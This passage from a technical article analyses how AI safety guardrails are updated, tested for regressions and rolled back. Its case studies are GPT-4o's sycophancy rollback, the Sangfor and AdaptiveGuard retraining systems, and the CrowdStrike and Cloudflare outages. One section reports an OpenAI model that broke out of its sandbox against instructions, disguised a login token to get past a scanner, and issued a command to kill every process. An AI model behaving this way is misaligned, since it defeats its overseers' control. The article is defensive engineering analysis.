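Adding focal distillation cut these regressions by up to half, and detection stayed competitive in most cases. Attackers reuse old malware with small changes, so a detector that no longer catches it is vulnerable to attack. Jailbreaks pose the same risk because they remain on public websites long after a developer has blocked them.

Ghiani and colleagues tested each update on both older and later apps. A guardrail developer could do the same by keeping dated sets of attacks. Negative flips on the old sets show which known attacks get through again, while negative flips on attacks collected after training show whether the update has made the guardrail worse at recognising new attacks.

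Antivirus programs also keep signatures, which are exact patterns from known malware, so that an update to the learned detector can't let the same file through again. A guardrail could keep a list of known attack prompts for the same purpose, but an attacker could get past it by changing a few words. An update can also make a model easier to fool with altered versions of an input, even if the model still classifies the original correctly. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls these regressions "robustness negative flips". A developer would have to repeat the attack on both versions of a guardrail to detect them, because a test on the original prompts would show no change.

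### Comparing versions from outside

A company that rents a model usually can't see its data, settings or weights, so it has to judge the model by its outputs. Chishti and colleagues give the example of bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that misrouted up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and inserted stray characters into some answers. The interface that customers' software used didn't change. Even when a provider announces an update, its release notes describe general improvements, and customers can't tell from them whether their own guardrails will still work.

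Outsiders with access to both versions can usefully compare their outputs. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of code-writing models, including commercial ones, by running their code and checking separately for wrong results, errors, slowness and poor style. GPT-4o did up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo at including the libraries its code needed, a weakness that an overall score might not reveal.

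But if the provider replaces a model without notice, the customer can no longer run the old version. The customer therefore has to save the model's verdicts on a fixed set of prompts in advance, along with the date and settings. Rerunning the prompts every week would reveal a change but not its cause.

Perspective, a Google service that scores how toxic a text is, shows what can happen without such a check. Researchers used its scores to compare language models, while Google retrained the classifier from time to time. Some studies scored a new model with the current classifier but copied older models' scores from earlier papers. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon et al., 2023) reports that rescoring the same answers with a recent version of Perspective changed the ranking of models in HELM, a public benchmark. Google has since announced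 that it will close the service at the end of 2026, after which researchers won't be able to rescore old results with it.

### Searching for differences nobody expected

A test set can only reveal flips on the kinds of prompt it contains. To find others, a developer can run the new version in shadow on live requests and collect those on which the two versions disagree. These requests don't need labels at first.

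Suppose the service with 10 million requests a day runs the versions that miss 20 and 30 of its 1,000 harmful requests. Each version also blocks 10,000 harmless requests, but the two sets share only half their requests. The old version then blocks 5,015 requests a day that the new version lets through, and 15 of them are attacks. A reviewer who reads these requests will find one new miss in about 330. In a random sample of everything the new version lets through, the reviewer would find one in about 670,000.

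The search is about two thousand times more efficient, but 99.7% of the requests it finds are harmless, and the new version was right to allow them. Grouping the requests by topic or language could help the reviewer spot a cluster like the Polish one. The search won't find attacks that both versions miss.

Researchers have also looked for differences inside the models, an approach called model diffing. In 2024, Anthropic researchers introduced one such method, the crosscoder, which learns a shared list of patterns that can reconstruct both models' activations on the same texts. Many of these patterns correspond to a recognisable concept. A pattern that seems to exist only in the new model could be something it learned in the update, including something no one thought to test.

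Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the standard crosscoder raises many false alarms. They compared Google's small Gemma 2 model before and after training for conversation, and the crosscoder marked many patterns as new that were present in both versions. Its training includes a penalty that keeps the number of active patterns small, and this penalty can remove a pattern from one model's side of the list even when that model uses it. With a different training rule, the team got far fewer false alarms. The patterns still marked as new included several connected with refusing requests.

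Even a truly new pattern may not affect a guardrail's verdicts. To find out, the developer has to write prompts that activate it and run both versions on them.

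## Rolling back a release

Developers sometimes discover a regression only after the new version has gone live. A rollback, which returns live traffic to an earlier version, is usually the quickest remedy because that version already exists. There are other options:

- A forward fix replaces the faulty version with a newer one. Anthropic's loosened biology classifier was a forward fix, and it took several weeks to make.
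- A threshold change keeps the faulty weights but makes the guardrail stricter or more lenient.
- A suspension withdraws the main model until the developer has a guardrail it trusts. Switching off only the guardrail would leave the main model with nothing but its own training to stop it from answering harmful requests.

A rollback removes everything in a release, including the parts that worked. Suppose a release stops a role-play jailbreak and also tightens the rules on medication. If only the medication rules cause problems, rolling back still makes the jailbreak work again. Developers who release one change at a time lose less when they roll back. A rollback also can't take back harmful answers that the main model has already given.

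### What a rollback has to restore

A guardrail's verdicts depend on more than its weights, so the developer needs to store several things together for each release:

- The weights.
- The threshold. Suppose version 7 blocks requests that score 0.50 or more, and version 8, which gives higher scores, blocks at 0.70. If the developer restores version 7's weights but leaves the threshold at 0.70, harmful requests that version 7 scores between 0.50 and 0.70 will get through.
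- The policy text, if the guardrail reads one.
- The preprocessing, meaning the steps that prepare a text for the classifier, such as shortening long conversations or removing invisible characters. A classifier that learned from text in one format may do worse on another.
- The version of the main model for which the developer tuned the guardrail. If the company has since replaced that model, a linear probe fitted to it won't work on the new one, and the developer would have to roll back the main model too.

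The stored version may also miss attacks discovered since its release, so the developer should test it on them before switching back.

After a rollback, the faulty version can still affect later ones through the training data. A developer that uses self-labelling has to remove the labels the faulty version assigned while it was live, or the same mistakes will return in the next release. Errors can also carry over if the developer uses the faulty weights as the starting point for the next version. Sangfor avoids this by retraining from the base model each time.

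### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has published an unusually full account of a rollback, though of a main model rather than a guardrail. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

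OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company usually tests many small changes separately and then combines them in one model. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal, a score that steers training towards some answers and away from others, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

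The combined model did well in most offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts. It also did well in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of its users with those of users on the old version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' doubts against the good test results, and it released the model.

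The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the model was too agreeable. A release gate for a guardrail can have the same weakness. If one moderation model labels both the training data and the test prompts, a new version that has learned the moderation model's mistakes will score well.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, the problem was clear. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. A slower rollout might not have helped much, since the small group of users in the A/B test had already rated the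 model favorably.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (made-up claims) could now block a release. It had previously treated its deception and hallucination tests mainly as metrics to track. It also committed to blocking releases based on testers' judgements or indirect measurements, even when A/B results look good. It planned early trials of some updates with volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that OpenAI does now block releases on such grounds.

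### When going back reopens an attack

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o without giving up much. Guardrail developers often can't roll back as easily, because they released the new version to stop an attack. Suppose version 7 of a guardrail misses a jailbreak that gets the main model to explain how to poison someone. Version 8 blocks the jailbreak but also blocks nurses and parents who ask about overdoses. Rolling back would let the nurses and parents get answers again, but it would reopen an attack that may by then be widely known. The table shows what each response would do.

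| Response | Known jailbreak | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to version 7 | Gets through | Answered |
| Run both versions and block if either objects | Blocked | Blocked |
| Roll back and add a narrow rule against the jailbreak | Blocked until attackers reword it | Answered |
| Roll back for vetted users only | Blocked for everyone else | Answered for vetted users only |
| Keep version 8 and send what it blocks to a weaker model | Answered by the weaker model, if at all | Answered less well |

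Running both versions can block more harmless requests than running one. If each version wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, the combined rate is 0.1% when they block the same requests and 0.2% when they block entirely different ones. In the earlier example, each version blocked 10,000 harmless requests a day and half of these were the same, so together they would block 15,000, or 0.15%. Running both also stops more attacks, because an attack has to get past both versions. Of the 1,000 harmful prompts in that example, the old version missed 20 and the new one missed 30, but only 15 got past both.

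This works well when a new version no longer catches old attacks, but it doesn't help the nurses, because version 8 still blocks their questions. Blocking only when both versions return "block" would let the questions through, but also the jailbreak. Version 7 returns "allow" and version 8 returns "block" for both, so no rule based only on the two verdicts can allow the questions and block the jailbreak.

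The scores contain more information than the verdicts. Cunningham and colleagues combined classifiers by taking a weighted average of their scores, then set the threshold so that the false-block rate on WildChat stayed at 0.1%. Combining two classifiers therefore doesn't have to increase false blocks. But their best combinations paired a linear probe with a separate classifier, which tend to pick up different signals. Two versions of one guardrail are more alike, so combining them would probably help less.

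The developer could also send requests on which the versions disagree to a slower, more accurate classifier. Two versions of a guardrail would normally disagree on only a small share of requests, so this should add little computation. It works only if the slower classifier can tell harmless requests from harmful ones, such as a nurse's from a poisoner's.

A narrow rule is quicker to make. The developer restores version 7 and adds a text pattern that matches the known jailbreak. Peng and colleagues found that such patterns are weak against modified attacks, so the rule may work for only a few days. It should have an expiry date, or old rules will accumulate until nobody knows which are still needed. The reverse approach, keeping version 8 and exempting medical questions, is riskier because someone planning a poisoning can claim to be a nurse.

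Rolling back a release for only some users works when the developer can check who they are. A hospital's staff could go back to version 7 while the public stays on version 8. Anthropic divides users in a similar way, though not as a rollback. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two releases of the same main model. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted security professionals and life scientists. Vetting takes time and doesn't help a worried parent at home. The developer also has to maintain two versions, and an attacker who steals a vetted account gets the one with looser safeguards.

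Anthropic faced a version of this dilemma with Fable 5's original biology classifier, which blocked even everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. The company had no narrower version to go back to, because it had started with a broad classifier so that it could release the model sooner. Anthropic says waiting for a better one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The wait for a forward fix was easier because people whose questions were blocked could still get an answer from a less capable model.

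The best choice depends on the harm. For biological weapons, keeping the new version with a fallback seems right, because one successful attack could do more damage than thousands of weaker answers. For most other attacks, a rollback with a narrow rule is probably better if the developer is already working on a forward fix. The poisoning example is harder because wrongly blocking an answer can also hurt someone, such as a child who has swallowed pills and whose parent needs an answer immediately.

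### Failures outside the classifier

Sometimes a guardrail stops working even though nobody has changed its weights. In an appendix on lessons from deployment, Cunningham and colleagues report that bugs in the surrounding software created effective jailbreaks during development and red-teaming. They warn that even a perfect classifier is useless if the system around it has a coding or configuration error. They give no examples there, but the error mentioned earlier, which let up to 128 tokens through after a flag, was a bug of this kind.

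Restoring old weights won't fix a bug that stops the classifier's blocks from taking effect. The classifier will still pass when tested alone, so the developer has to test the complete system as users reach it. Regularly sending known attacks through the live service would reveal the bug.

Like guardrail developers, security companies release frequent updates to keep up with attackers. They have had similar failures on a much larger scale, including two updates that caused major outages.

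| | Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the update | Traits used by a bot-detection classifier | Patterns of suspicious behaviour |
| Cause of the crash | More than 200 traits, over the software's limit | A pattern needed a 21st input, but the software supplied 20 |
| Spread | The company's whole network | Windows machines that received the update |
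| Time until the company replaced the faulty content | About 3 hours | 78 minutes |
| Time until recovery | Under 6 hours | About 10 days |

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. Its classifier scores each request to help customers block bots, using a file of traits that the company regenerates every five minutes. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries. The classifier normally used about 60 traits, so a limit of 200 had seemed generous.

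Engineers were changing the database in stages, so at first some of the new files were good and others were bad. The network kept recovering and failing again, and staff suspected an attack. More than two hours passed before they focused on restoring an old file, which took another 53 minutes. A guardrail team could lose time in the same way, because a sudden rise in blocked requests could come from either attacks or a faulty release.

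For customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software, the system kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so those who used the score to block bots blocked many genuine visitors. A bad guardrail release would be more like this than like a crash, because it would keep running and give wrong verdicts.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that the company introduced in its Falcon security software in February 2024. A definition listed 21 inputs for a new kind of detection pattern, but the program supplied only 20. The tests and the first patterns accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never read it. In July, a new pattern required a specific value for that input, and the program tried to read an input that didn't exist. The tool that checked new patterns was also written for 21 inputs, so it approved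 the pattern.

CrowdStrike released full versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that rapid pattern updates didn't go through these stages. Four earlier patterns of the same kind had worked, so the company trusted the fifth and sixth more than it should have. Restoring the old content protected machines that hadn't yet received the update, but it couldn't repair those that had already crashed.

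Both companies then slowed their fast updates. CrowdStrike now sends new patterns to a small group first and waits for data before widening the release. It also lets customers decide when and where to install them, tests every input with specific values, and has added rollback tests to its plans. Cloudflare had another outage in December while rushing to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a widely used programming library. According to Cloudflare, the first change was going out gradually, but in both of its outages the change that broke the system reached the whole network in seconds without passing through any gates. The company concluded that such speed is "rarely necessary" and began to introduce controlled releases for configuration changes.

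Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes this work, which the company had finished by May 2026. If the system now receives classifier data it can't read, it refuses the update and, where possible, keeps the last good configuration, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". Where this isn't possible, teams have decided case by case whether to let traffic through with reduced functions ("fail open") or stop it ("fail close"). A developer faces the same choice when a guardrail crashes. If it fails open, the main model answers without any screening, and if it fails closed, users get no answer. A developer with an old version on standby could usually switch to it instead.

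The comparison with guardrails holds for how the updates spread. Because speed seemed essential, both companies let protective updates skip the checks that ordinary software had to pass. The comparison is weaker for detection. Crashes are obvious, so a release to 1% of machines would probably have exposed both faults within minutes, whereas a small rollout of a guardrail may never reveal the attacks it misses. Reverting a guardrail should be easier than reverting CrowdStrike's update, since most guardrails run on the developer's own servers rather than customers' computers.

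### Suspension and return

A rollback needs an earlier version that handles the problem better. When Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic had no earlier guardrail known to stop the technique. On 12 June, three days after the model's launch, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

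The order to suspend access was legally an export control, but concern about the safeguards seems to have prompted it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a possible jailbreak. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Access returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls and Anthropic trained the new classifier described earlier.

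The dispute shows why developers need to agree in advance how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a suspension. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have started to draft a scale with four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can use it, and how easy it is to find. The fix for a jailbreak that scores low on all four could wait for the next retraining, while a high score could justify an immediate block.

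An emergency fix may also be stricter than necessary in the long run. By September, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. It expected its cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60% less often in each session of Claude Code, its programming tool. Much of the drop may come from the more permissive policy, so the figure doesn't show how much more accurate the classifiers became.

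OpenAI also withdrew a model that only its own staff could use, then brought it back with more monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was designed to work by itself for long periods. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and went on to use it.

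In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using a login token to reach other systems' private solutions. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. A guardrail that checks one action at a time can miss this, because each step may look harmless.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It then added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has checked it. Staff tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt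 to get round the safeguards.

The replay is a sensible test, but it provides limited evidence. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so some failures may not have come up again. The severity ratings are also questionable. OpenAI classed one missed action as low-severity, although it was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop. The command did no damage only because it timed out before it ran.

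## A commercial guardrail retrained within a day

Sangfor retrains its guardrail with a system called SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails). Ming and colleagues, who built it, describe six rounds of retraining between April and June 2026.

Version 0 went live on 30 March. Sangfor had trained it on about 200,000 Chinese and English records, mostly prepared by its in-house defenders to meet clients' requirements. Each later round added one threat that the guardrail handled badly. Three of the six threats were ways to disguise a request: rewriting it in classical Chinese, wrapping it in role-play, or turning it into a system of equations. The other three were subjects missing from the training data: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice (such as switching on an exhaust fan during a gas leak), and help with gambling.

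### The six steps of a round

A round takes about 16 hours if the new version passes its tests at the first attempt.

1. A person confirms the failure. SESG looks for possible failures in live traffic, and the defenders check what it finds. They describe the threat and supply at least 30 real examples. The description also sets the boundary. Coaching someone to bet is harmful, for instance, but analysing gambling for a regulator is not. This takes about two hours.
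2. Language models generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples in about five hours. For a new disguise, they take plainly worded requests from a pool of over 100,000 and rewrite both kinds in the same style.
3. SESG checks the labels, using the defenders' description. One check looks for harmless text labelled as harmful, such as a warning against gambling. Another looks for harmful text labelled as harmless, such as a betting guide presented as neutral analysis. SESG also checks which kinds of harm the whole batch covers.
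4. SESG rebalances the batch around the deployed version's errors. Together with the checks, this takes about three hours.
5. SESG trains a new version on the new and old data, which takes about six hours on eight GPUs.
6. A routing rule decides whether to deploy the new version, correct it or generate new data.

### Rebalancing around the deployed version's errors

The deployed version classifies each generated example eight times. SESG calls an example hard if any of the eight verdicts is wrong or if the average confidence is 0.8 or less. It keeps every hard example and adds a limited number of easy ones:

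easy examples kept = rate × number of hard examples with the same label

The rate is 0.5 for the label that the deployed version handles better and 0.25 for the other. If there aren't enough easy examples, SESG keeps all of them.

With gambling, the guardrail's main fault was letting harmful requests through, so most of the hard examples were harmful. The reported dataset sizes imply about 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. SESG added 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy harmless ones, for a total of 2,740. The extra harmless examples are there to stop the new version from blocking too much. (A caption in the paper describes the rates as shares of the easy examples, but the dataset sizes fit only the formula above.)

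Ming and colleagues compared this method with several alternatives. The table shows the results on 357 harmful and 399 harmless messages related to gambling.

| New training examples | Number | Miss rate (%) | False-block rate (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (version 0) | 0 | 57.42 | 17.79 | 52.42 |
| The full batch | 4,000 | 3.08 | 2.01 | 97.32 |
| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 10.08 | 8.77 | 90.06 |
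| Rates reversed | 2,980 | 3.36 | 8.02 | 94.00 |
| Rates as chosen | 2,740 | 1.12 | 1.50 | 98.61 |

Reversing the rates added 380 easy harmful examples and removed 140 easy harmless ones. The resulting version wrongly blocked 32 of the 399 harmless messages, compared with 6 under the chosen rates.

The team repeated the comparison on role-play, where version 0 had the opposite fault and blocked most harmless requests. Reversing the rates raised the miss rate from 2.30% to 4.68% and left false blocks almost unchanged. In both cases, the new version got worse at what the old one had done well, which supports the team's explanation that easy examples preserve existing skills. However, the paper reports only one result per setting, and two training runs on the same data can differ.

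The role-play table also seems to contain an error. It gives an F1 of 89.37 for training on hard examples only, which is identical to the share of attacks caught, but the error rates in the same row imply an F1 of about 93.6. If 93.6 is correct, dropping the easy examples lowered the role-play F1 by about 5 points instead of the 9 reported.

Keeping every hard example can favour mislabelled ones, as happened when Piet and colleagues retrained on the least certain requests. *Dataset Cartography* (2020), a study of how models learn from individual training examples, suggests that examples that are hard for a model to learn may be mislabelled. If SESG generates a harmless question but labels it harmful, a deployed version that correctly allows the question will appear to have made an error. SESG will then keep the bad example unless the label checks catch it.

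### Starting again from the base model

Each round of training appears to start from the base model, Qwen3-1.7B, and adjust all its parameters on the data retained from every round so far. This is the procedure given in both the description of the training step and the listed settings, although some passages of the paper describe the new version as a further-trained copy of the deployed one.

This protects against catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills when it trains on something new. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), about training a much larger language model, calls mixing in old data a simple and effective remedy. SESG uses all of its retained data every time.

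This almost certainly includes the original 200,000 records, though Ming and colleagues don't say so explicitly. A few thousand examples of six threats would hardly teach a guardrail everything else it has to block, and training on so few wouldn't take eight GPUs six hours.

If so, the rebalancing saves less computing than the team suggests. Six full batches would add 24,000 examples. SESG kept 50% to 70% of each batch, which made the total training set only about 3% to 5% smaller. The saving would grow over many more rounds.

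Starting from the base model also keeps a faulty version's weights out of later ones. But a version that has gone live still affects later training data, because its errors determine which generated examples SESG keeps. A developer who rolls back a faulty version should therefore also redo any selection based on its errors.

### The routing rule

SESG tests the new version on the threat that started the round and on separate test sets for all earlier threats. The rule uses only F1 scores:

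| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| F1 on the new threat is below 90 | Generate new data and retrain |
| F1 on the new threat is at least 95, and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points against the previous version | Deploy |
| Anything else | Correct the version with reinforcement learning, then test it again |

In the corrective stage, the guardrail produces eight answers to each training example and receives a reward for correct verdicts. Training penalizes misses more than false blocks and gives more weight to examples that the guardrail often gets wrong. If the corrected version still fails, SESG generates new data. A person takes over if regeneration fails a second time.

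Two of the six rounds needed the corrective stage, which added about eight hours to each. It raised the score on classical Chinese from 92.65 to 96.65 and on role-play from 93.46 to 98.44. In the role-play round, it also improved the scores on all four earlier threats. But the score on requests disguised as equations, which the guardrail hadn't yet been trained on, fell from 73.19 to 68.67. The rule couldn't detect this drop because it covers only threats from the current and earlier rounds.

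The 5-point limit never affected a decision in these six rounds. The largest loss on an earlier threat was about 2 points before correction and 0.8 points in a version that went live. The limit applies to each round separately, so losses could add up to much more than 5 points over many rounds.

The rule also leaves out general performance. Ming and colleagues tracked six public benchmarks, but a bad result on these could not block a release. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, the score was 77.00 at version 0 and 77.75 at version 3, then fell to 73.76 at version 4. It recovered to 76.95 at version 5 and ended at 76.76. The rule would have allowed the 4-point drop at version 4 even if it had covered this benchmark.

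### Results over six rounds

Every round brought the new threat above the 95-point bar, and the scores remained high in later versions.

| Threat | F1 before its round | F1 after its round | F1 at version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
| False territorial claims | 24.62 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 70.00 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
| Help with gambling | 59.97 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
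| Role-play | 87.33 | 98.44 | 97.87 |
| Equations | 68.67 | 97.00 | 97.00 |

The largest gain was on false territorial claims, where the score rose from 21.56 at version 0 to 98.98 at version 2. Version 6 scored slightly higher than version 0 on five general benchmarks and slightly lower on one. The team also repeated all six rounds with three other base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and got much the same pattern.

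From April to June, Sangfor had 15 threats to add, including these six, and SESG handled 14 of them. The other was an attack in a low-resource language, one with little text for models to learn from. SESG failed on it twice because the models that generate its data are weak in such languages, and the defenders then took over the case.

A round of SESG took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, while the defenders' manual method took 40 to 90 hours. Ming and colleagues say SESG takes roughly a fifth of the time, but that is the most favourable comparison (16 hours against 90), and the least favourable (24 against 40) gives three fifths. The count starts when the defenders begin confirming a failure and ends with a trained model, so it excludes the time a threat goes unnoticed and the release review, which the paper mentions but doesn't time.

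Monthly output rose less than the hours would lead one to expect. The defenders used to handle at most three or four threats a month, and SESG handled about seven. Only 15 threats needed attention, so SESG may have been able to handle more.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Ming and colleagues built both the system and the six main test sets. They kept the test messages separate from the training examples and published the sets, so outsiders can test other guardrails on them. But they drew many of the messages from cases the deployed guardrail had got wrong. This makes the scores before each round lower than they would be on an ordinary sample of the same threat, and so exaggerates the improvement.

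The comparison with other companies' guardrails is also uneven. Version 6 beat eight of them on all six threats, but it had trained on thousands of examples of each threat and they had not.

To check that the gains weren't limited to Sangfor's traffic, the team reproduced three published attacks similar to the disguises in the study. These sets contain only harmful messages, so false blocks can't lower the score, and precision is always 100%. The F1 score then makes the results look better than the miss rate does. With F1 written as a fraction,

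miss rate = 1 − F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

Version 6 had an F1 score of 92.36 on LogicBreak, an attack that uses formal logic, which means it missed about 14% of the attacks. On CC-BOS, an attack that uses classical Chinese, the miss rate rose from 5% at version 3 to 13% at version 5, while F1 fell only from 97.33 to 93.05.

An F1 score can hide false blocks. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, tested 15 guardrails on disguised requests in Russian. Two had nearly the same F1, 86 and 85, but one blocked 3% of the harmless requests and the other, the researchers' own model, blocked 13%.

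SESG's rule allows differences of this size. The test set for dangerous safety advice has 128 harmful messages and only 56 harmless ones. A version that caught every harmful message but wrongly blocked 13 of the harmless ones, or 23%, would score 95.2 and pass. On the role-play set, a later version could raise the false-block rate from 1.7% to 22% and still lose less than 5 points. The corrective stage could lead a version to block more harmless messages, since it penalises misses more heavily than false blocks. A separate limit on the false-block rate would stop such versions from passing, and SESG already has the data to apply one.

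There is no sign that false blocks rose this much in the six rounds. In the role-play round, the main improvement was in the false-block rate, which fell from 66.87% in version 0 to 1.71%, while the miss rate hardly changed. On XSTest, a benchmark that tests for excessive caution, the score rose from 79.74 to 82.68 over the six rounds, but version 6 still scored lower than six of the eight other companies' guardrails.

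Low false-block rates on these sets may not carry over to other harmless text. Sharma and colleagues tested an earlier guardrail at Anthropic and found that it wrongly blocked 1.50% of one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% of a harder set. Ming and colleagues report no false-block rate for live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues did compare their systems' refusal rates in the first week after deployment, and a similar figure for each of Sangfor's releases would show whether customers saw more blocked requests. Ming and colleagues also don't say whether Sangfor ever rolled back a version.

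SESG also handles only single requests or single exchanges. The results therefore say nothing about attacks that develop over a long conversation.

### AdaptiveGuard and threats that look ordinary

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that triggers its own retraining. The researchers were responding to a weakness they had found in Llama Guard, which caught 72% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 12% of the same requests encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits.

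AdaptiveGuard looks for unusual requests. It turns each request into a list of numbers, *f(x)*, and measures how far this lies from the average safe request and the average unsafe request in its training data:

distance = √( (*f(x)* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f(x)* − *μ*) )

Here *μ* is the average for one class. The matrix Σ describes how the numbers normally vary, so a difference counts for more where they usually vary little. If even the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, the system treats the request as unfamiliar and updates the guardrail. The update trains only an adapter, the small set of extra weights described earlier, so it takes much less computation than retraining the whole model.

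In the team's own tests, the detector recognised about 95% of jailbreaks across ten kinds, and the guardrail typically reached its best performance on a new kind after two updates. Adapters also preserved old skills better than retraining all the weights, with an F1 score on ordinary prompts of 85 compared with 80. Unlike SESG, neither method trained on the old data again, so the comparison doesn't count against SESG's choice of full retraining.

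These tests were easier than live use. Every request that triggered an update was a real jailbreak, so the correct label was always "unsafe". The reported precision implies that the detector also flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. On a service with 10 million requests a day, someone would have to label about 350,000 flagged requests, nearly all harmless. When the team trained one guardrail on all ten attacks in turn, it tested each attack only after the updates for that attack, so the results don't show whether later updates weakened the guardrail's detection of earlier attacks.

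Ming and colleagues compared AdaptiveGuard with SESG on Sangfor's six threats. AdaptiveGuard's detector never flagged false territorial claims or dangerous safety advice, because the messages looked ordinary. For example, a question that treats a Chinese city as part of South Korea is worded like any other question about the city. AdaptiveGuard therefore received no updates for these two threats, and scored 18.80 on the first and 70.05 on the second.

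On the other four, the detector flagged 20% to 60% of the examples. The team gave AdaptiveGuard all of SESG's generated examples anyway, and it scored between 86 and 95. It was sometimes faster than SESG and did slightly better on DeepInception, a published role-play attack (98.85 compared with 97.08). An unusualness detector could therefore give useful early warning of new disguises, but a developer needs another way to find harmful requests in ordinary language.

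The comparison still favours SESG, because Sangfor had already found all six threats. The "14 of 15" figure counts only identified threats, and nobody knows how many others passed both systems unnoticed.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) instead looks for new threats by searching newly published research on jailbreaks, for example every week or month, and adds the attacks to a knowledge store that the guardrail consults. It also learns from its own feedback, and no person has to approve the updates. The search could alert a developer to attacks that haven't yet appeared in its traffic. It is less likely to help with a subject such as gambling, where users need no jailbreak because the guardrail hasn't learned to block the request.

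## Small losses that add up over many releases

Creep is a gradual decline through a series of releases, each of which passed its gate. SESG's routing rule would allow it, because a new version can score up to 5 F1 points lower than the previous version on an earlier threat. Suppose version 1 scores 95 on a threat and each of the next five versions loses 5 points on it. Version 6 then scores 70, though no release has broken the rule. If the guardrail makes no false blocks, its miss rate on that threat has risen from about 10% to 46%.

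Developers can also miss a decline because testing every version on the same prompts inflates the scores.

### How small losses accumulate

Creep happens when four things are true:

1. The gate lets small losses through. A margin does this openly, but a gate without one does it too if the test is too small to detect a small loss.
2. Each candidate competes only with the version it would replace, so every accepted loss lowers the standard for the next release.
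3. Losses outweigh gains.
4. Nobody compares the latest version with much older ones.

Small losses and gains mostly cancel out over many releases unless the losses outweigh the gains. If each of 20 releases is equally likely to raise or lower the miss rate by half a percentage point, the total change will typically be about 2 points in either direction (0.5 × √20). If all 20 raise it, the total is 10 points. A guardrail's miss rate on old threats could well rise in most releases, because each release aims at a new threat and the developer accepts slightly worse performance elsewhere.

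Each loss can be too small to notice. A non-inferiority gate with a one-point margin and 2,400 prompts per version would pass a new version about half the time if its miss rate had risen from 2% to 2.3%. Ten releases that each added 0.3 points would raise the miss rate from 2% to 5%. The guardrail in the earlier example would then miss 50 attacks a day instead of 20.

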